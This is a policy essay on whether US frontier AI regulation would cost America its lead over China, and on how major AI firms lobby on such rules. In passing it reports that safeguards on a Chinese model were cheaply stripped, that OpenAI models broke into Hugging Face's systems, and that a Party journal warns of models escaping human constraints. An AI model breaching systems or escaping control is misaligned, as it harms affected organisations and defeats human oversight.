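In the joint British and American tests in July, Kimi K3 also scored far below the top American models in hacking. Its overall score was 32.2 percent, against their average of 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

### How much time would each duty cost?

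A developer can write a safety plan while a model is still training, so the main burden is staff time. The Future Society's estimate of five evaluators for three months comes to 0.025 percent of a year's labour at a company with 5,000 employees. If progress fell in proportion, the company would lose about two hours of progress a year. A yearly audit that occupied 20 employees full time, a generous assumption, would set it back a day and a half.

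Tests that a model must pass before release would take longer, and recent government testing is a rough guide to how long. AISI and CAISI had results for Kimi K3 within eight days of its launch, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after that model came out. Neither was a formal approval, which would also need time for decisions and appeals. The last row of the table therefore assumes a three-month wait.

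| Duty | Delay | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | 2 hours a year | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Yearly audit | 1.5 days a year | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Outside tests before release | 8 to 22 days per model | 4 to 12% | 9 to 24% |
| Official approval | 3 months per model | 50% | 100% |

The time lost to audits adds up, but at a day and a half a year it would take more than a century to use up a six-month lead. If a waiting period made every American model come out three months late, the public frontier would stay three months behind where it would otherwise have been, but the gap would grow only if the lost revenue slowed work on the next model.

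Delaying a model's release also affects customers more than research. The developer can keep using the finished model to build its successor, and the government could let the armed forces or cyber defenders use it before the public release. The delay would therefore reduce the American lead in laboratory capabilities by less than the lead in products on sale.

The estimates could still be too low. A regulator with few testers might develop a long queue if several companies each release several models a year. Liability could also lead a company's lawyers to hold a model back longer than any official would, and nobody has a good way to estimate that delay. The China argument is therefore more plausible against SB 1047, which included liability and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, than against SB 53, which included neither.

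### Would Chinese developers keep going?

China already regulates AI, and in one respect more heavily than any American state does. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, the provider cannot launch until officials accept the filing. The content must uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, providers prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it ought to refuse. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

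China's rules come close to requiring permission before release, but their main purpose is to control political speech. They also exempt research and products not offered to the Chinese public, so they do little to slow the training of more powerful models. A Chinese developer might wait months to launch a chatbot at home while its researchers work on the next version.

China may adopt stricter rules. Its economic planning agency said on November 3, 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion,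 in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

These statements weaken the assumption that Chinese leaders see no danger and would never accept limits. But the statements aren't laws, and leaders who fear losing control of AI may still want to have it first. Their aims may also differ from those of American companies. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese policymakers were not trying to reach artificial general intelligence and wanted to put AI to powerful use instead. If Chan is right, delaying the most advanced American models by a few weeks matters less than talk of a race suggests,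 though Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government.

American frontier laws would barely affect Chinese developers even if states could enforce them abroad. The leading Chinese open-weight models of late 2025 were far below the compute threshold, and CAISI put Z.ai's revenue that year at $105 million, about a fifth of California's revenue threshold. Being exempt gives Z.ai an advantage only over the largest American companies, because an American startup of the same size would be exempt too.

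On the other hand, some Chinese progress depends on American releases. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other means. They want American companies to slow down, and they argue that the important figure is how large the gap would be if that happened. A Chinese developer cannot distil a model that nobody outside an American laboratory can use. If American models came out later, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to distil them, so the American lead would probably shrink by less than the delay, though nobody has measured how much less.

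### Chips, energy and talent

Computing power explains far more of the US lead over China than regulation could. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, about 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though both figures are speculative. By comparison, The Future Society estimated compliance costs at 0.07 percent of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations.

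The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers are still not far behind the frontier. The News reported that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, attributed this to openly shared models, which let Chinese developers build on one another's work "despite significant compute constraints". The commission added that China's use of AI in factories, logistics and robotics produces data that helps improve the models.

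The United States leads in funding, with private AI investment of $285.9 billion according to Caixin's summary of the Stanford index, but China generates more than twice as much electricity. An American developer that waits a year for a data centre's grid connection loses far more time than it would to any audit. The evidence on talent is mixed. American organisations released 50 of the models that Stanford counted and Chinese organisations released 30, but China had the largest share of the most influential papers, at 41 percent.

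A government that wanted to protect the US lead would therefore gain more from policies on chips, power supply and researcher immigration than from removing a duty to publish safety plans. Regulation would matter as much only if it delayed releases by months or made investors withdraw much of their money.

### What the lead is worth

The Chinese military is interested in the models that Chinese companies give away. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 People's Liberation Army tender for a cyber training facility that required suppliers to integrate DeepSeek, and another military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. A lead in AI models benefits the United States if its own forces and cyber defenders use better models sooner.

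An American lead over China doesn't protect anyone by itself. In a foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), two committee chairmen describe a series of breaches at large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models were behind the frontier, so a longer American lead would have helped the banks only if someone had used it to find and fix their weaknesses before the attacker did.

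Some safety duties could lengthen the American lead over China. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models from theft, and a rival that steals a model's weights catches up with it at once. Other American companies could learn from incident reports that someone is distilling their models through fake accounts. Opponents who treat all oversight as a delay don't count these gains.

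Whether a rule is worth its delay depends on a comparison:

cut in the chance of a disaster × harm from the disaster > rise in the chance of losing the lead × harm from losing it

Suppose someone thinks Chinese dominance and an AI disaster would be equally bad. A safety plan that takes two hours a year barely changes the chance of losing the lead, so it would be worth having if it made a disaster even slightly less likely. An approval system that used up half of the lead might raise the chance of losing it by several percentage points, so it would have to reduce the risk of disaster by much more. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be ten times worse than a disaster would demand ten times the reduction in risk. That person could still accept the lighter requirements but would have good reason to reject the heaviest.

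### Would limits on American open models leave the world to Chinese ones?

Customers who want to download and modify a model can't use a closed American one. If American developers stopped publishing weights, these customers would turn to Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi, and nobody would be safer, because the Chinese models would still be free to download. This was one theme of the July 2026 open-weights letter, whose signatories warned against restrictions that would "drive innovation overseas" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

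Chinese models were already ahead among open models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that they made up 41 percent of downloads over a year from the leading site for open models, and that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. Downloads are only a rough measure of how much a model is used, because an automated system may download the same model thousands of times and a single copy may serve millions of people.

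Other evidence suggests that businesses now do serious work with open models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. By contrast, it says, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work, despite the excitement over that model in January 2025. By August, Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

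Chinese developers gained this position while no American law restricted open release. Meta kept its strongest model closed for its own reasons, and Chinese companies published theirs with help from state funds and subsidised computing power. Repealing SB 53 would not lead American companies to release open models again, because the law never stopped anyone from publishing one. The argument is much stronger against future limits that only American developers would obey. If a ban or a strict release test kept an American model off the market while a comparable Chinese one stayed available, the United States would lose customers and influence without reducing the risk.

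The proposal in *Just Security* to make tests a condition of access to the American market would bind Chinese developers too, but it would cover commercial services, not private copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

The White House was drafting plans in August to make countries choose between the American and Chinese AI camps, according to a Reuters report cited in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Countries would find that demand easier to accept if American companies offered a good model they could run on their own computers.

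### The House investigation of Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, two Republican House committee chairmen, John Moolenaar (Select Committee on China) and Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security), published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They looked at three companies as examples and, in the portions Bot Mutiny reviewed, did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. Slashdot, reposting a CNBC article from July, noted that some government departments ban Chinese models but private companies may use them.

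- Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot. The public found out only when an independent developer identified it.
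- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending is a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models. The chairmen accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. They worry more about hidden flaws and dependence. Bot Mutiny reports that they cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. They also cite a test in which spending about $4,400 cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Refusals can be reduced in American open-weight models too.

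The chairmen compare Chinese AI to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company said replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer raises prices or changes the terms for later versions. Customers who want those later versions are more exposed to such changes, and the chairmen note that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

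They made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- build up American open-weight models
- set a standard for tracing where a model came from
- create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product
- keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- test Chinese models systematically.

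The first recommendation is close to what open-source advocates want. The others would add rules, and some could burden small companies more than frontier laws do. A bill of materials would require a startup that has never trained a model to find out and record what its suppliers used, and a small federal contractor might have to replace its cheapest tools. Here, fear of China has led politicians to propose more regulation of AI, including of ordinary users.

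### Where the opponents divide

Several prominent critics of AI rules also oppose the chip export controls meant to keep China behind. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, arguing that they had reduced American companies' market share and pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. David Sacks, a venture investor, defended some chip sales for a similar reason, arguing that Chinese developers who can buy American chips stay dependent on American hardware and software, and that Huawei loses customers whose money would help it develop better chips.

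The US government moved partly in this direction in December 2025, when it approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, then the company's second most advanced AI chip. Critics reply that such sales give China the computing power it most lacks. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so at the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H200s could complete 10^26 operations in 29 days. That is nearly seven times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Qwen3-Max. It makes little sense to cite the race with China as a reason to oppose a duty that takes American developers a few hours a year, and then to sell China the chips to train much larger models.

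It is also doubtful that China can be kept dependent on American chips. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) concluded that Beijing wants control of the "full AI stack", from chips to applications, and Chan described the same aim. If so, Chinese companies will buy American chips only until their own are good enough.

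Someone can oppose both safety rules and export controls without contradiction if they believe that the rules slow Americans down and the controls backfire. China's progress since 2022 gives some support to the belief that the controls backfire, though it doesn't show what Chinese developers would have achieved with unlimited chips. Opposing both policies also suits Nvidia, which would sell more chips without either, so its view of what helps the United States deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's view of open-weight models.

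The sides are different in the debate over limiting Chinese models. Many startups and investors want to keep access to the models because they are cheap and companies can run them on their own computers. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost", and that China knows this. Amodei sides with the startups here, although he wants tighter chip controls.

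## Do the largest AI companies gain from oversight, and do they want it?

A few companies dominated frontier AI before any American frontier law took effect, mainly because the best models cost billions of dollars to build. Some kinds of oversight could still help these companies, especially against open-weight rivals. But the large companies' behaviour doesn't fit the simple prediction that incumbents seek regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and the rules OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed since then are fairly close to what those two companies already do.

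### Why so few companies build frontier models

A developer pays to build a model once, however many people use it:

cost per customer = cost of building the model ÷ number of customers + cost of serving one customer

Suppose two companies each spend $2 billion on a model, close to The Future Society's estimate for one trained with 10^26 operations. If the first has 100 million customers and the second has 2 million, the first has to recover $20 per customer and the second $1,000. A safety law that cost each company $1.5 million would add 1.5 cents per customer for the first and 75 cents for the second. The law would widen the gap between them, but the cost of building the model creates a gap more than a thousand times as large.

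Companies with popular services also have data that newcomers lack, such as records of where a model failed and how users corrected it. Newcomers can reduce this advantage through distillation, which means training their own models on a leading model's outputs.

Companies that already have customers raise money more easily. Anthropic raised $30 billion in one round in February 2026, about 130 times what Fei-Fei Li's World Labs had raised by the time of the SB 1047 debate. Much of the industry's money comes from cloud and chip companies, which then sell computing power to the developers they fund. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic.

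Distribution also helps the largest companies. Google can put its Gemini models in front of everyone who uses its search engine or an Android phone, and Microsoft can add AI to Word and Excel, while a startup has to persuade each customer to try something new.

The venture firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These three shares alone give 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770, and American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when the total exceeds 1,800.

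However, the leaders have changed places quickly. Menlo put OpenAI's share at 50 percent in 2023, almost twice its share two years later. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei 2025) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, doubling about every three months. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and by December 2025 it was the fourth most valuable private company in the world, according to Senate testimony by its head of national security (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). xAI, founded in 2023, took less than two years to train the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 operations.

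Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had some reason to call AI "a competitive industry" in its letter against SB 1047, because the leading companies compete hard with one another. But joining them takes billions of dollars, and in September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs still wrote of a "handful" of laboratories developing the most capable systems (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

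Frontier AI laws did not cause any of this concentration, since California's took effect only in 2026. They could still make it worse, but delays, liability and limits on open weights are more likely to deter newcomers than the cost of paperwork.

### What the opposing investors own

Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in incumbents as well as startups. It has backed OpenAI, xAI, the French developer Mistral, and two laboratories founded by former OpenAI executives, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, and agreed in November 2025 to put up to $10 billion into Anthropic.

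These holdings give a16z conflicting interests. If oversight protected OpenAI from competition, as a16z warns, the firm's OpenAI shares would gain value. That makes its opposition a little more credible than if it had invested only in startups. But OpenAI and xAI would also have to pay for compliance, and a16z would share that cost as an investor.

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab help explain why a16z cares so much about where legislators set thresholds. Both raised at least $2 billion before they had significant revenue. SB 1047's spending test could therefore have covered them from their first large models, while SB 53's revenue test exempts them from most duties.

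Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, sees a different financial motive. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) surveys 18 a16z investments and argues that the firm profits from weak regulation. For example, a16z invested $1 million in Doublespeed, which uses thousands of phones to run fake social media accounts that pass off AI-generated advertising as posts by real people. Other investments include gambling platforms and AI companion apps. These investments are a reason to discount the firm's views on consumer protection, but a much weaker reason to discount its views on frontier AI law, since SB 53 would not apply to a business like Doublespeed.

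Investors on the other side have financial interests too. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, publicly defended Anthropic in October 2025 and acknowledged that Greylock had invested in it.

### Is private power the real danger?

Some supporters of oversight reverse the capture argument. They think the main danger is that a few companies will control a very powerful technology without answering to anyone, and that blocking regulation preserves that arrangement. OpenAI now makes a version of this argument. Lehane argues that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks, and that public standards, independent checks and transparency would reduce the concentration of power.

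Safety rules limit what a company can decide alone, such as whether to keep quiet about a serious incident, but they don't reduce its market share. A company that publishes an excellent safety plan can still overcharge its customers or refuse to supply a competitor, so addressing market power requires other remedies as well.

Antitrust law is the usual remedy for concentration. In September 2025 a federal judge who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised internet search barred the company from making exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini app. Such an order can stop a company from using one monopoly to build another, but it can't make a frontier model cheaper to train, so it does more about distribution than about the other causes of concentration.

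Antitrust enforcement can also conflict with safety. Ball wants developers to share what they learn about making models safe, but he warns that direct exchanges between competitors could break antitrust law, and suggests using a government or private body as a go-between. OpenAI has asked Congress for legal certainty on this point. In September 2026 it also proposed that frontier laboratories agree on standards among themselves, with or without government support, and called for shared rules on when to slow or stop development. An agreement among the market leaders to slow down could prevent an accident, but it could also closely resemble a cartel restricting supply, and a newcomer would have good reason to want a public body in charge of it.

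A second remedy is public computing power. OpenAI supported the CREATE AI Act in 2024, a bill to give researchers access to AI computing and data. At $2 per chip-hour, a frontier training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, and developing the model could cost ten times as much in total. A programme too small to train frontier models could still let universities study and adapt existing open-weight models, but it would not create a competitor to OpenAI.

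Legislators can also make duties rise with a company's size. Ball argues for regulating frontier companies instead of individual models, because a fixed compute threshold eventually applies to smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Regulating the company would also cover models it uses internally and never releases.

### OpenAI's position since 2023

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw the licence from developers that broke safety standards. He added that he didn't want to slow down smaller startups or open-source projects. Later that month, Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models. Licensing is the most burdensome of the requirements usually proposed, and large companies can most easily bear the delay it causes, so these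 proposals fit the regulatory capture theory better than almost anything either company has asked for since.

OpenAI was less keen on strict rules in private than in public. Time reported in June 2023 that it had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. In a 2022 paper for those officials, the company argued that general-purpose systems like GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk.

When California produced an actual bill, OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Scott Wiener on August 21 that it supported SB 1047's focus on safe development, but that frontier models should be a federal matter. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave three main reasons:

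- The federal government has the expertise and intelligence needed to judge risks from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and states would compete with it for scarce specialists.
- A patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China.
- The bill could drive engineers and companies out of California.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). That was nearly true, since Kwon objected to having the state's Attorney General and a new state board enforce the bill but did not explain what was wrong with the audits, the shutdown requirement or the duty of care.

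The federal measures Kwon offered as alternatives were also much lighter. He named three bills OpenAI supported, which would have backed a government AI safety institute, provided research computing and funded AI education. None would have imposed safety duties on developers. He praised President Biden's executive order partly because its provisions "reinforced our existing practices". OpenAI's record in 2024 therefore resembled the pattern Yew and Judge describe, in which a company points to its safety work and to voluntary measures while resisting a binding law.

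By 2026 OpenAI was asking for binding rules. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, proposed yearly outside audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and security for model weights. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would also have to undergo its tests before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks.

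OpenAI noted that frontier developers already gave CAISI models to test before release. Making this testing compulsory would therefore change less for OpenAI than for a developer with no such arrangement. OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and to judge each system together with its safeguards. This could help closed developers win government contracts, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. But the advantage would be limited, since the government could run an open model with its safeguards in place.

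OpenAI's blueprint offered a complete federal approach to AI when policymakers in Washington were looking for one, which gave the company a chance to set the agenda. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the blueprint appeared one day after a White House executive order on AI, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

In July, OpenAI described its strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress later adopts nationwide. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois but warned other states against adding much to them. He argued, as a16z does, that a patchwork of state laws would take resources away from safety, especially at startups. He also didn't want states to carry out highly technical reviews.

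In September, OpenAI went further, calling for mandatory national rules before Congress adjourned and endorsing four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405 on AI auditors. Lehane admitted that the company had earlier declined to endorse some of these bills and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. Six days later he backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. OpenAI had already proposed a federal mandate of this kind in its June blueprint, although CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company had never supported one before.

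Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". But in October 2025, weeks after Newsom signed the bill, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to have backed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies follow federal standards instead. Both accounts can be true only if OpenAI's support came after the bill had passed, too late to help its sponsors.

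### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta, two of the world's richest companies, both lobbied against SB 1047, which according to the regulatory capture argument would have protected them from competition. Google has been more willing than Meta to accept lighter rules. It signed the European code of practice in 2025, with some complaints, while Meta refused.

Microsoft's position has changed more. Eighteen months after proposing licences, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith, published a joint statement with Andreessen and Horowitz on November 1, 2024. They wanted governments to regulate only where the benefits outweighed the costs, and to focus on misuse of AI. They also asked for open-source developers to have the same freedom as others, and for AI to have a "right to learn" from data. An incumbent had therefore endorsed almost exactly a16z's programme.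 In September 2026, however, *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) named Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies raising alarms about AI safety.

Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 complicates the arguments of both sides. In August 2024 he said California should probably pass the bill, which would have covered the largest models of his company xAI, then trying to catch up with OpenAI. The leading incumbents opposed the bill and one of their best-funded challengers supported it, the reverse of what one would expect if it favored incumbents. Musk had warned about AI risk for years, so conviction is a plausible explanation. He may also have welcomed restraints on OpenAI, which he was suing.

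The incumbents' opposition is strong evidence that they expected SB 1047 to cost them more than it would cost their rivals. It doesn't show that they oppose every rule. Salop and Scheffman's condition depends on who bears the cost, so these companies could consistently resist liability while welcoming a standard they already meet.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Anthropic came closest to supporting SB 1047. In July 2024 it offered its support if legislators made changes, including dropping the planned Frontier Model Division and limiting enforcement before any harm had occurred. On August 21, after that month's amendments, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. OpenAI sent its objections the same day. Anthropic endorsed the lighter SB 53 in September 2025.

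On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to write AI law for the whole country.

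Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei published a longer answer a week later, pointing out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main requirements and saying Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state laws but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He also said it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

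The point about the exemption is strong, because a company that wanted to burden its smaller competitors would be unlikely to ask legislators to exempt them. Anthropic's revenue was well above the threshold, so it had volunteered for duties that the exempt companies did not have.

Amodei's point about customers is weaker. Most of Anthropic's startup customers build products on its models, so his argument shows only that Anthropic would not want to harm startups of that kind. Startups that train their own models are competitors, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in having fewer of them.

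Sacks offered no evidence of intent beyond Anthropic's public warnings and its support for state laws. He also exaggerated Anthropic's role, since one company can't have been behind most of the AI bills states considered that year. SB 53 would be hard to call capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because its light duties and high threshold give Anthropic little advantage.

The fight also strained Anthropic's relations with the White House. Amodei spent part of that December in Washington trying to repair them, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025). The company had a $200 million agreement with the military and sold its models across the government, so it risked losing business by annoying the administration. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and noted that the White House had recently approved its app for government use. A company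 can accept political damage for a strategy that it expects to benefit from later, but accepting that damage is at least some evidence of conviction.

### From Anthropic's framework to its leaked bill

Anthropic asked for much more in 2026 than it had supported in California. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduces proposals that include legal authority for governments to block or deter dangerous releases. In the full framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with no product, which a revenue test would miss. It might also cover the best-funded companies in a16z's portfolio.

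Covered developers would publish a risk report every six months. They would also give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and the unredacted report, and the evaluator would then publish its own review. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. The framework also tries to stop developers from picking a lenient evaluator, through measures such as assigning highly rated ones at random.

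Anthropic's main option for blocking models could give closed developers the kind of advantage described in the section on open weights. It would let an agency act if a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards working. An open-weight model would be less likely to pass this test because users can remove its safeguards. The test would apply only to very large developers, so it might stop Meta from releasing the weights of its best model but would not affect a university.

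On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). Many safety advocates were furious. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The table includes the bill's conditions for blocking a model, as described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

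| | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly audits, plus regular assessments by certified specialists | Independent evaluators, with published standards and perhaps licences | Independent evaluators, who can certify themselves |
| Power to block a model | None | Several options, from agency orders to court orders | Court order only, for an imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
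| State frontier laws | Congress overrides them once a full federal framework exists | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Congress overrides them |

The draft also gave evaluators less influence over whether a model was blocked. In June, one of Anthropic's suggestions was for an agency to act only on specific findings, such as an evaluator's conclusion that a model was too dangerous. Under the October draft, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He thought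 the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because states could no longer suspend a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Such audits would be bad for safety, but newcomers could easily afford them. If Anthropic had wanted to raise its competitors' costs, it would have done better to ask for expensive, licensed auditors. The draft looks more like an attempt to limit the government's power over all developers, including Anthropic. That fits the worry of Wei's experts, who expected companies to seek weak rules more than rules that shut out competitors.

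The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic feared the government's power over it more than it worried about the government's ability to control everyone else. Hashim attributes this to Anthropic's treatment by what he calls a capricious executive branch. He also thinks the draft has good provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, some of them better than the FRONTIER Act's.

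Within days, Anthropic decided to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on October 20 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, had said the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough". The episode shows why a company's public framework is a poor guide to its lobbying. Without the leak, outsiders would have kept judging Anthropic by the stronger June version.

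### What explains the companies' positions?

Sincere concern about AI explains some of what these companies have done. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support when its largest competitors opposed the bill, and after seeing what its newer models could do, OpenAI endorsed bills it had not previously endorsed. But concern alone doesn't explain why Anthropic drafted a weaker bill than the one already before Congress, at a time when public worry about AI was growing. OpenAI also changed its mind after a summer in which its own models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so it had reason to expect new rules regardless of its position and to want to help write them.

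Both companies also tend to favour duties that cost them little. Safety frameworks, reports on new models and government testing before release were already common among the leading laboratories when OpenAI and Anthropic proposed making them compulsory. The companies may recommend these precautions because they think them sensible, or because a requirement would raise a careless competitor's costs while barely changing their own. The public gains either way if the precautions work. Neither company has pushed for the duties that would cost it most, such as broad liability for what users do with its models, although OpenAI does oppose blanket legal immunity.

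OpenAI's behaviour is best explained by its wish for one national rule. The company has changed its mind about audits and state laws, but every major statement it has made since 2024 has favoured putting federal rules first. In 2024 that amounted to opposing the only binding bill close to passing, and in 2026 it meant supporting state laws as long as they matched one another and Congress eventually replaced them. Anthropic also prefers a federal standard, and it asked the Trump administration for national transparency rules in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. Until the leaked draft, it had differed from OpenAI mainly in demanding that Congress pass a strong federal law before overriding state laws.

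In September 2026, OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). A month later, safety groups made a similar complaint about Anthropic's own draft. Incumbents evidently don't share one plan for using regulation, and each can object to a weak rule that a competitor has shaped.

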